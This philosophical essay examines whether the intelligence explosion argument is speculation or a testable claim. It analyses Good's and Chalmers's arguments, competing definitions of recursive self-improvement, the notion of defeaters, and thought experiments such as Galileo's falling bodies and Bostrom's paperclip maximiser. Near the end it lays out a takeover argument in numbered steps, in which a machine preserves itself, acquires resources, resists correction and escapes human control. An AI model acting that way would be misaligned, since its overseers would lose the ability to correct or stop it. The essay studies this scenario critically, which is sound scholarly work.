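# Is the Intelligence Explosion Argument Speculation or a Testable Claim?

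## What the intelligence explosion argument claims

An intelligence explosion is a rapid and accelerating growth in machine intelligence, driven by machines that improve machines. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument for expecting one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993)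 includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, but many later writers omit it.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is odd in a paper he called "Speculations" and devoted to a theory of how the brain works. He even wrote "who am I to guess" about the principles that later machines would use. The famous passage also claims more than its argument supports. If people build a machine that designs better than they do, it can probably design something better than their best design, which was the machine itself. That yields one step of improvement. An explosion needs many steps, each large and quick. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but the total improvement would never exceed twice the first gain.

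Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's idea to a 1959 text. A simpler version than the famous one appeared in Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, and began with a lizard. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, Good argued, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good again wrote that science would "unquestionably" develop explosively at that point. An editor of the volume cautioned that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the concern is serious and economists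 still raise it.

### What the words mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word *superintelligence* common, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach that level of ability, and decades of ordinary engineering, with people in charge throughout, would be another.

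In a note to the 1962 essay, Good defined an explosion as growth "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Some economists require much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It uses a separate term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, for when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs have stopped growing. A machine that became a thousand times more capable in a year and then stopped improving would meet Good's definition but not the paper's. So a proof that nothing physical can grow to infinity would do little to weaken Good's argument, though it might be a problem for a particular equation.

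The term *singularity* is looser still. Vinge used it for the point at which "our old models must be discarded" because something more intelligent than people is driving events. The word was older. Vinge quotes Stanislaw Ulam's report that John von Neumann spoke of an approaching singularity in human history, though von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technological progress in mind. Economists have since given the term numerical definitions. One from William Nordhaus, included in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), puts the singularity at the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. An economy could grow that fast with plentiful machines no more intelligent than people. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) therefore warns readers not to confuse an intelligence explosion with a general economic speed-up.

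The term *recursive self-improvement* currently causes the most confusion. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that everyone uses it to mean some kind of feedback in which AI models' abilities contribute to making better models, but people disagree about what else it requires. For some people, any such feedback counts. By that standard the process is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

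*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the term far more strictly, as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It adds that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a more technical criterion. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and these gains must continue along the whole sequence of systems. The criterion can be met whether or not people take part.

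A process can meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. If a machine builds its successor with no help, but each new generation takes twice as much work as the last, the process meets Anthropic's condition but not Sunehag's. If people in a laboratory choose every research question, but each model halves the work that the next improvement takes, the process meets Sunehag's condition but not Anthropic's. Two people may therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It is safest to use the phrase broadly, to mean AI contributing to the making of better AI, provided that the speaker also says how autonomous the contribution is and how strong the feedback is. The "self" does not have to be a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated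 tests and computing infrastructure together, and cautions that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement.

### Four claims that run together

Even with the words settled, people who argue about the intelligence explosion often have different propositions in mind:

1. **Possible:** an intelligence explosion could happen.
2. **Conditional:** an explosion would follow if machines reached a certain ability.
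3. **Probable:** an explosion is likely to happen.
4. **Dated:** an explosion will happen by a stated time.

Good's 1962 essay contains something of all four, with very different degrees of confidence. Good wrote that the explosive development would follow "unquestionably" once the machine existed, but thought it only "odds on" that no ceiling would keep machine intelligence below gifted human standards. He gave the year as 1978, "for what it is worth", and acknowledged that his expectations might be altogether wrong.

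The claim that an intelligence explosion is possible is the easiest to support. It needs an argument that no law of physics or theorem of logic rules one out, and most critics will grant that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attacks the whole idea at length but says that the objections do not make it physically impossible. He argues that defenders must do far more than establish possibility, and must give good reasons to expect very fast growth to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude.

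The conditional claim needs a mechanism and some estimate of its strength. It leaves open whether anyone will ever build the machine. Someone can accept the claim and think the machine is centuries away, or reject it and expect the machine next year. Good applied the word "unquestionably" to this claim, but some later writers have been less certain. Cunningham and colleagues quote the word and reply that an explosion may not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find or the feedback loop may run short of something it needs. Yudkowsky is far more sympathetic to Good but also treats the question as open. In Yudkowsky's account, the outcome depends on the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence. Low returns would give a "fizzle", in which better machines arrive and life goes on much as before.

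The phrase "a certain ability" is also a difficulty, because writers set the threshold differently. Good set it at surpassing every person at every intellectual activity. David Chalmers, the philosopher who in 2010 rewrote Good's paragraph as explicit premises, set it at AI of greater than human level, and several recent authors set it at the automation of AI research alone. Someone who leaves the threshold vague can't be proved wrong, because they can always say that a machine that failed to set off an explosion was not able enough.

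To call an explosion probable is to claim both that an ultraintelligent machine would probably lead to one and that someone will probably build the machine. The probability of an explosion by Good's route is the probability that someone builds the machine, multiplied by the probability that an explosion follows if they do. A person who puts the first at 50 per cent and the second at 40 per cent should put the explosion at 20 per cent, so an explosion can be unlikely even when both steps are fairly plausible.

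Vinge's essay claims that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." It argues from competition that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only let someone else gain it. That is a decent reason to expect people to keep trying. But it supports the conclusion that they will succeed only if "can happen" means that continued trying would be enough, which is a much stronger claim than that no physical barrier exists.

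Predicting a date requires all of this and a timetable. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which was more cautious than the 1978 date but also wrong. Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement in computer hardware and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of at least 60 per cent that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark's forecast could come true without an explosion, since it is only about the arrival of such a model. Vinge and Good also assumed that an explosion would follow once the machine they predicted existed.

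Good's missed dates count against his sense of timing and the guesswork behind it, but they don't test his claim that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, because nobody built the machine. Similarly, correctly predicting the year in which AI first trained its successor would not show that an explosion must follow.

For most of the time since 1965, people could leave these distinctions to philosophers because machines did very little AI research. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic describes itself as handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement. Legislators now discuss the process by name. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist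 who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, told the Associated Press that pursuing recursive self-improvement to full autonomy is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Whether he is right depends heavily on which of the four claims is true, and the conditional now concerns machines that companies are openly trying to build.

### Speculation and testable claims

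To speculate is to make a claim about the world without knowing of evidence for it, usually to try to explain or predict something. The word need not be an insult, and Good used it without embarrassment. A claim is testable if, together with stated background assumptions, it makes some possible observations more likely than rival claims do. The assumptions matter because a general idea about intelligence predicts very little until someone specifies what a more intelligent machine could do, how to measure it, and what resources the machine would have.

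A claim can be both speculative and testable, because a claim with little evidence behind it now can still be checked against later evidence. Good's date of 1978 for the machine is an example. The essay supports its estimate of the machine's cost by counting the neurons in the human cortex, but it gives no comparable reason for the date, which was a guess. The date was still easy to test, and by 1979 it had clearly failed.

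Good's 1965 argument mixes several kinds of statement. It opens with a definition, which needs no evidence. It then deduces that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was speculation in 1965, since Good had no evidence about how much better a machine's successor would be or how long it would take to design. The twentieth-century forecast was a testable claim that failed.

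The same mixture appears among critics. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls recursive self-improvement "another speculative concept" but also reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote most of the company's new code. These are consistent if "speculative" refers to the autonomous loop and not to the coding. Salvaggio mainly objects that AI models have improved most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code, and that this need not make them good at choosing research questions or recognising that an approach has failed. This claim is also testable, because researchers can give AI systems open research questions and see what they do.

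## Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, numbered the premises of his version of Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He uses three labels. *AI* means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, and *AI+* means artificial intelligence beyond that of the most intelligent person. *AI++*, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

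1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. Once there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades, so Chalmers allows far more time than Good or Vinge did. A *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples would be a nuclear war that destroyed the computer industry or a worldwide decision to stop creating such systems.

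The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But it is easy to construct a valid argument with false premises. A journal symposium on the paper drew 26 responses, and Chalmers answered many of them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his count, only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged in detail with his arguments for the premises.

### Getting to human-level AI

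Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. People will in time be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Such an emulation would be AI, so there will be AI unless a defeater prevents it.

Several philosophers and scientists have denied one of these steps. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no program can simulate. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer, and that if brains exploit some unusual physical process, engineers could build a device that does too. The philosopher John Searle argued that an emulated brain might have no mind at all. Chalmers therefore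 measures intelligence here entirely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical helps to drive the brain and that nobody could reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In the symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that human existence is poor evidence that the task is easy. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks the question will live on such a planet and look back on a history in which evolution succeeded. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence,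 because people would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were intelligent. Chalmers accepted much of this and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, behind emulation.

Another commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers's answer depends heavily on the time limit being "within centuries". He allows the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever remains of the brain's structure, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

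Premise 1 depends less on either argument now than in 2010. Chalmers listed machine learning as another possible route, and AI companies have since taken it, without emulating a brain or rerunning evolution. He also wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and a sceptic who relied on similar caution today would be taking a risk. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and this doesn't weaken his case against the explosion.

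### Extendible methods

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on *extendible methods*. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. If the first AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will produce AI+. Most of this is true by definition. The substantive claim is that the first AI will come from an extendible method, or from one that soon leads to an extendible method.

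Some methods of making intelligence are clearly not extendible. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers observes that getting better at conceiving them would not make the children geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Software that people write, train or evolve looks more promising, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or an evolutionary algorithm.

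This became a bigger problem in 2012, when emulation took the primary role in supporting premise 1. The best argument that there will be AI then relied on a method that does not, by itself, lead to AI+. Chalmers had already answered that emulated researchers, on fast hardware or in large groups, could speed up the search for a better method, and that a working emulation would teach people a great deal about how thinking works. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about research and no longer close to true by definition. The problem matters less if the first AI comes from machine learning, which Chalmers counted among the methods that people could probably extend.

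The extension also has to go far enough to cover the distance between an average person and the most intelligent person who ever lived. It could fall short if human intelligence is already at or near the highest possible level, or if people's ability to build intelligence runs out at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds both suggestions implausible, and he is surely right that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit.

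The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argues in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no methods are extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false. But this kind of hardness concerns how fast the work grows as problems get bigger without limit. It does not rule out a machine that is much better than people, who face the same hard problems. McDermott also objected that no method is extendible forever. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small, finite extension and that premise 3 does not use extendible methods at all.

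### The chain of machines

The explosion happens in premise 3, which depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*. The thesis is that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers combines it with mathematical induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case guarantees the next.

Suppose, for example, that human designers have an intelligence score of 100 and the best machine they can design scores 110.

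1. The designers build the machine that scores 110. It is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are.
2. By the proportionality thesis, it is also at least 10 per cent better at designing. The best design within human reach scored 110, so the best design within the machine's reach scores at least 121.
3. The machine builds that successor. The successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than its own designer, so it can design a machine that scores at least 133.
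4. The same reasoning applies to every later machine, and each one is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer.

The score passes 200 at the eighth machine, 1,000 at the twenty-fifth and 10,000 at the forty-ninth. The last figure is a hundred times the human score, a level Chalmers gives as an example of what might count as superintelligence.

The argument needs a first machine more intelligent than people, as well as the proportionality thesis. If the best machine people could design scored 90, it would be a worse designer than they were. By the same thesis, its best successor would score no more than 81, and the scores would keep falling. Chalmers calls this possibility a "failure of takeoff", and it is why he needs AI+ before the induction can begin.

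Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for 49 generations of 10 per cent gains, in one family of designs whose members can keep producing others in the same family. However, the four steps above do not imply how long a generation takes. For 49 generations to fit into three decades, each would have to take about seven months. Chalmers supports the timing separately, by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

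Now suppose that each gain is half the one before. The first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, and the gains after that are 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on. If the humans score 100, the first four machines score 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and no later machine passes 121.4. If every gain is a percentage of the original human score instead, the limit is exactly 120. In both cases every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but the gains add up to only about 20 per cent. That would be an impressive improvement on human intelligence, but much smaller than the difference between a mouse and a person.

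Even when shrinking gains don't add up to a limit, progress can be extremely slow. If each generation's gain were 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5), the machines would eventually pass any score, but they would take about 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundred times the human level.

McDermott objected in the symposium that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already exclude such a series, since a machine counts as the next member of the chain only if it beats its designer by at least a fixed amount. He is right about the definitions, but the difficulty remains. If gains shrink, at some point no machine can build a successor that qualifies, and Chalmers's chain stops. McDermott doubted that there will always be another qualifying successor,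 and a definition can't settle whether there will be.

### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His positive evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10 per cent gain in abilities related to intelligence to produce breakthroughs, and therefore a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. He also suggests that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, but that this advantage allowed him to design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance.

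Thorstad replies that this is a single observation. Sceptics can agree that a little extra ability once made a large difference. They doubt that it will keep doing so through a long series of improvements, and one case can't show that it will. The case also comes from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. If returns do diminish, as Thorstad argues on other grounds, we would expect them to look best at the beginning.

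He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, which suggests that the two do not rise together. Chalmers can reply that he allows other capacities to replace intelligence, so his argument works just as well if it is about design ability throughout. But then the example has to show that a slightly better designer produced a much better *designer*, and Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. The argument also depends on counting the difference between Turing and an average person as small, and it is hard to see any other reason to do so.

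This criticism leaves the thesis unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. Chalmers's other considerations add little support, because most of them concern how far intelligence could rise above the human level. He notes that the space of possible minds is vast, and that designers can jump to a distant, promising part of it as well as improve gradually on what they have. When the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computing machines could never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so there is plenty of room within it. These are good reasons to think that AI++ is possible, but they provide very little evidence about whether each step towards it makes the next step as easy as the last.

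Chalmers also argues, as a fallback, that even if machines came close to the limits of clever design, speed and numbers alone could produce something very close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in about five years. Such a being would matter, but he stipulated in the 2010 paper that extra speed does not by itself count as extra intelligence, so the fallback supports a different conclusion from the one in the numbered argument.

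A teacter in one of Chalmers's audiences, at Berkeley, offered a revealing test of the thesis. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The argument has the same structure as Good's, but hardly anyone will believe its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that it may fail because nobody can train the first superteacher, or because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, especially as the pupils' brains approach their limits. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that machines differ from pupils in both respects. They may well, but this defence relies on facts about machines that the form of the argument does not supply.

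Chalmers seems to agree. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, and he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. Later defenders have looked for the missing evidence. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to recent philosophical critics with data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. They also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support.

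### What "absent defeaters" does

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009 and criticized it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He complained that Chalmers had described a defeater as more or less anything that people or nature could put in the way of AI. Without a proper classification of defeaters, Pigliucci argued, the argument amounts to saying that something is true unless something else shows that it isn't.

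Chalmers answers this in the published paper. He points out that if a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly trivial, so he restricts the term to things that stop a system from using a capacity it has. Some defeaters are motivational, since people or machines may not want to build a successor, or someone may prevent them. Others are situational, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Diminishing returns and upper limits on intelligence are not defeaters, because they would mean the system never had the capacity. If gains shrink too quickly, premise 3 is therefore false, because its exception for defeaters does not cover that case.

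So a critic can say what would make the argument fail, but it is hard to tell whether a premise was false or a defeater intervened. Suppose a company builds an AI+ in 2035, and thirty years later nothing far beyond it exists. Perhaps each generation improved less than the last, in which case Chalmers was wrong about premise 3. But perhaps governments banned the work, investors lost interest, or the machines saw no advantage in creating their own replacements. In any of these cases a defeater intervened, so the outcome would not count against the argument.

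A shortage of computer chips is harder to classify. One person could say that the AI+ had the capacity to build a better machine but lacked the chips. Another could say that it lacked the capacity, because building its successor would take an impossible quantity of chips. In a footnote, Chalmers concedes that the line is blurry and that resource limitations might fall on either side of it, but says this will not matter much for his purposes. It matters a great deal for testing the claim, because if returns diminish as each improvement takes more computing power than the last, the failure of premise 3 will look exactly like a shortage.

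Chalmers also gives examples of each kind of defeater but no complete list, so a defender can add new ones later to explain why superintelligence has not arrived. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they mean that no delay, however long, has to count against the conclusion. The 2012 replies include a small example. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that, before any superintelligence arrives, humanity is likely to destroy itself or be destroyed by the creators of a simulation in which people live. Chalmers disputed the part about simulations but was otherwise "happy enough with the limited conclusion" that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. Someone can therefore believe that superintelligence will almost certainly never exist and still accept the whole numbered argument.

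Chalmers's conclusion that "there will be AI++" is closer to a conditional than a forecast, because it holds only if there are no defeaters. To make it a forecast, we would need to know how likely defeaters are. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a sympathetic contribution to the symposium, agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater but does not consider it very likely. Neither gives a probability. To test the whole argument more directly, its defenders would have to state in advance how much time, money and computing power a machine should need to build a sufficiently better successor, and agree that premise 3 is false if a willing machine has all of it and still fails.

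## What a thought experiment can and cannot show

Good and Chalmers both relied on thought experiments, drawing conclusions from imagined cases without carrying them out. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers a chain of machines designing machines, neither of which existed for them to study. Physicists have learned a great deal from thought experiments, and some of the results have lasted for centuries. Successful thought experiments work for reasons we can identify, so we can check whether the same reasons apply to Good's machine.

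### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle taught that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. In a 1638 dialogue, Galileo imagined a large stone falling at a speed of eight and a small stone falling at a speed of four, and asked what would happen if someone tied them together.

1. The small stone is slower, so it should hold the large one back. The pair should fall at a speed of less than eight.
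2. The pair weighs more than the large stone alone. By Aristotle's rule, it should fall at a speed of more than eight.
3. Nothing can fall both slower and faster than eight, so Aristotle's rule is false.

In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher James Robert Brown considers Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies the most beautiful ever devised. He doubts that Galileo ever dropped anything from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. If Galileo had, onlookers might have concluded that Aristotle was roughly right, because a cannon ball falling through air lands before a musket ball.

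Galileo's argument is powerful because it relies almost entirely on premises that a follower of Aristotle would accept. He already believes that heavier objects fall faster, and he would find it hard to deny that a slow stone drags on a fast one or that two stones weigh more than one. Galileo shows that these beliefs contradict each other, so no measurement could show that they are all true.

Even so, the argument proves less than it seems to. *Parts of Falling Objects* (2020) puts it into formal logic, but relies on a principle that Galileo never stated. The argument also works only against the claim that speed depends on weight alone. If you drop two balls of the same size but different weights into honey, the heavier one will sink faster. There is no contradiction, because tying the balls together changes the shape of the sinking object as well as its weight. Brown adds that Galileo's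 method could not refute a theory that red things fall faster than blue ones, since two red things tied together are no redder than one.

Brown thinks that once Aristotle's rule is ruled out, it is obvious that all bodies fall at the same speed. Other philosophers are more cautious. El Skaf, in *The Function and Limit of Galileo’s Falling Bodies TE*, discusses the view that the case shows only that a body's natural speed is independent of its weight. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, notes that anyone who thinks knowledge of nature comes from observation will doubt that pure thought could prove a law about it. The cautious view seems right to me, because speed could logically still depend on something other than weight. Physicists later proposed a "fifth force" that would make bodies fall at slightly different rates depending on their chemical composition,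 and they had to look for it with experiments.

### Where the conclusion comes from

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that imagining things can teach us about nature only by transforming what we already know. In his view, thought experiments are "disguised, picturesque arguments". We can check one by writing out its premises, including any that the story leaves unstated, and seeing whether the conclusion follows. The story may help people follow the argument, but it adds no evidence.

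Norton supports this with pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite results, including a pair about a helicopter rotor. In the first experiment, the rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. Norton then doubles the rotor's radius, halves its rate of rotation, and shapes the blades so that it moves twice as much air at half the speed. The lift is still *mv*. Repeating this step forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that does not turn but still holds up the helicopter. The second experiment starts with a rotor that is standing still and produces no lift. Doubling its size doesn't change that, so repeating the step forever leads to an infinitely large rotor with no lift.

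At least one of these arguments must contain a false premise or a bad inference. The error is probably in assuming that what holds at every step also holds after infinitely many steps. Good also takes one plausible step and imagines repeating it. The shrinking gains and the "teaching explosion" in the previous section showed how that can go wrong.

Brown disagrees with Norton about the best cases. He argues that no new observations went into Galileo's argument and that its conclusion is not a truth of logic, so Galileo must have learned it in some other way. Brown proposes that people can sometimes perceive a law of nature directly with the "mind's eye", much as some mathematicians believe they perceive mathematical objects. He offers a picture of a staircase of squares that makes clear that 1 + 2 + 3 + … + *n* equals *n*²/2 + *n*/2. Mathematicians usually prove this by induction. When Brown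 asked audiences of mathematicians whether they could see an induction in the picture, about half said yes and half firmly said no.

That result is interesting, but it doesn't settle whether pictures work as arguments. We don't need to settle that here, because Brown accepts that these insights are fallible and thinks that very few thought experiments provide them. If a defender of Good claims simply to *see* that an explosion would follow, a sceptic will deny seeing it, and they will then have to discuss premises, as Norton recommends.

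The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes another explanation, from the physicist Ernst Mach. He thought that people pick up a large store of "instinctive knowledge" from experience and that thought experiments let them use it. One of his favourite examples was a chain draped over a wedge with frictionless sides. It is hard to say whether the chain will slide. But if we add links underneath to join its ends into a loop, it clearly won't, because otherwise it would go round forever, and we know from experience that nothing does.

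Mach's account may explain why Galileo's case feels much firmer than Good's. Everyone has a lifetime of experience with heavy objects and with slow things holding back fast ones. In 1965 nobody had experience of machines that design better machines, and even now nobody has watched a machine far beyond human ability design a better one. People who find the explosion obvious must be getting their instincts from somewhere else, perhaps compound interest or films.

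The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about this kind of borrowed instinct. He called some thought experiments *intuition pumps*, because they are built to produce a strong reaction, and wrote that people often abuse them, "though seldom deliberately". He criticised Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Jackson expects us to agree that Mary learns something new when she first sees a red tomato, and concludes that physical facts are not all the facts. Dennett changes the story so that Mary is shown a bright blue banana. She isn't fooled, because someone who knew every physical fact about colour vision could tell it was the wrong colour. Changing that one detail makes the original reaction much less secure.

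Dennett recommended routinely changing the settings of a story to see which of them produce the result. Small changes to Good's story can easily change its outcome. If each machine takes ten times as long to test as the one before, progress becomes very slow. If the machine is a superb designer but needs a new factory for each design, progress can go no faster than the factories can be built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Dennett for being too harsh on everyday concepts in general, since Galileo used little else to reach results that physicists still accept. That is fair, but Galileo's conclusion, unlike Good's, survives a change of settings, because it doesn't depend on how heavy the stones are.

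### What Good's machine and the paperclip maximiser establish

Part of Good's argument resembles Galileo's. Someone might believe that a machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity but that people would always have to design the machines. These beliefs contradict each other, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good could show this by reasoning alone, and the point was worth making in 1965.

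But someone can expect the machine's successors to be only slightly better, or very slow to arrive, without contradicting themselves. The argument still needs the premise that the gains will be large and quick, which doesn't follow from Good's definition of the machine because he defined it only by its ability to outdo people. We can add rapid improvement to the definition, but then we are assuming the explosion we meant to prove.

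Nick Bostrom's *paperclip maximiser*, from 2003, has a different purpose. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth, and then a growing part of space, into paperclip factories. It isn't hostile to people, but it has a use for everything they need and no goal that would make it stop.

Bostrom's story challenges the belief that a very intelligent machine would have decent goals. Some experts hold a similar view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The story shows that this position needs a premise connecting intelligence with decent goals. People who assumed that connection without noticing now have to defend it.

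Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points to a tradition in ethics, going back to Immanuel Kant, which holds that greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality and a better ability to act on it. A philosopher in this tradition could argue that the paperclip maximiser is impossible as Bostrom describes it. Bostrom therefore needs a separate argument for his *orthogonality thesis*, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, because anyone who accepts the story has already accepted that a system can be highly intelligent without being moral.

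The story also gives no evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the maximiser is superintelligent from the start. Swoboda and colleagues set out the longer argument to which it belongs:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, the machine will probably find it useful to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities.
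3. Its abilities may rapidly pass those of humans through an intelligence explosion.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. If it is by then superintelligent, people will be unable to regain control.

The intelligence explosion is the third step, which Swoboda and colleagues take from Good. The paperclip maximiser helps explain the first two steps and makes the last two vivid, but it gives someone who doubts the third step no reason to accept it. People often come away from the story more worried about the whole argument, which makes it a good example of an intuition pump.

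### From possible to probable

A scenario can prove that something is possible, expose a hidden assumption, illustrate a mechanism or forecast an event. Each of these requires a different kind of support, but people often credit the same scenario with all four.

A thought experiment can show that an event is possible according to the best available theory without showing that we should expect it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature that guards a door between a hot box of gas and a cold one. It lets fast molecules into the hot box and slow ones into the cold box, so heat flows from cold to hot, which the second law of thermodynamics was supposed to forbid. Maxwell's theory implied that heat could also flow this way by chance, but with an extremely small probability. A kettle on a block of ice could therefore boil, but this is too unlikely to expect.

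Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, distinguishes what is possible under the laws of nature from what people can build. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and nothing known rules out much greater intelligence. This supports the physical possibility of superintelligence, but gives much less support to the claim that any particular group of engineers could build a machine that triggers an intelligence explosion.

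Exposing an assumption shows that an argument has a gap, but its conclusion may still be true. Even if Mitchell has no good reason to think that superintelligent machines would care about people, they still might. Similarly, critics who find the missing premise in Good's argument have not shown that successive machines would improve slowly.

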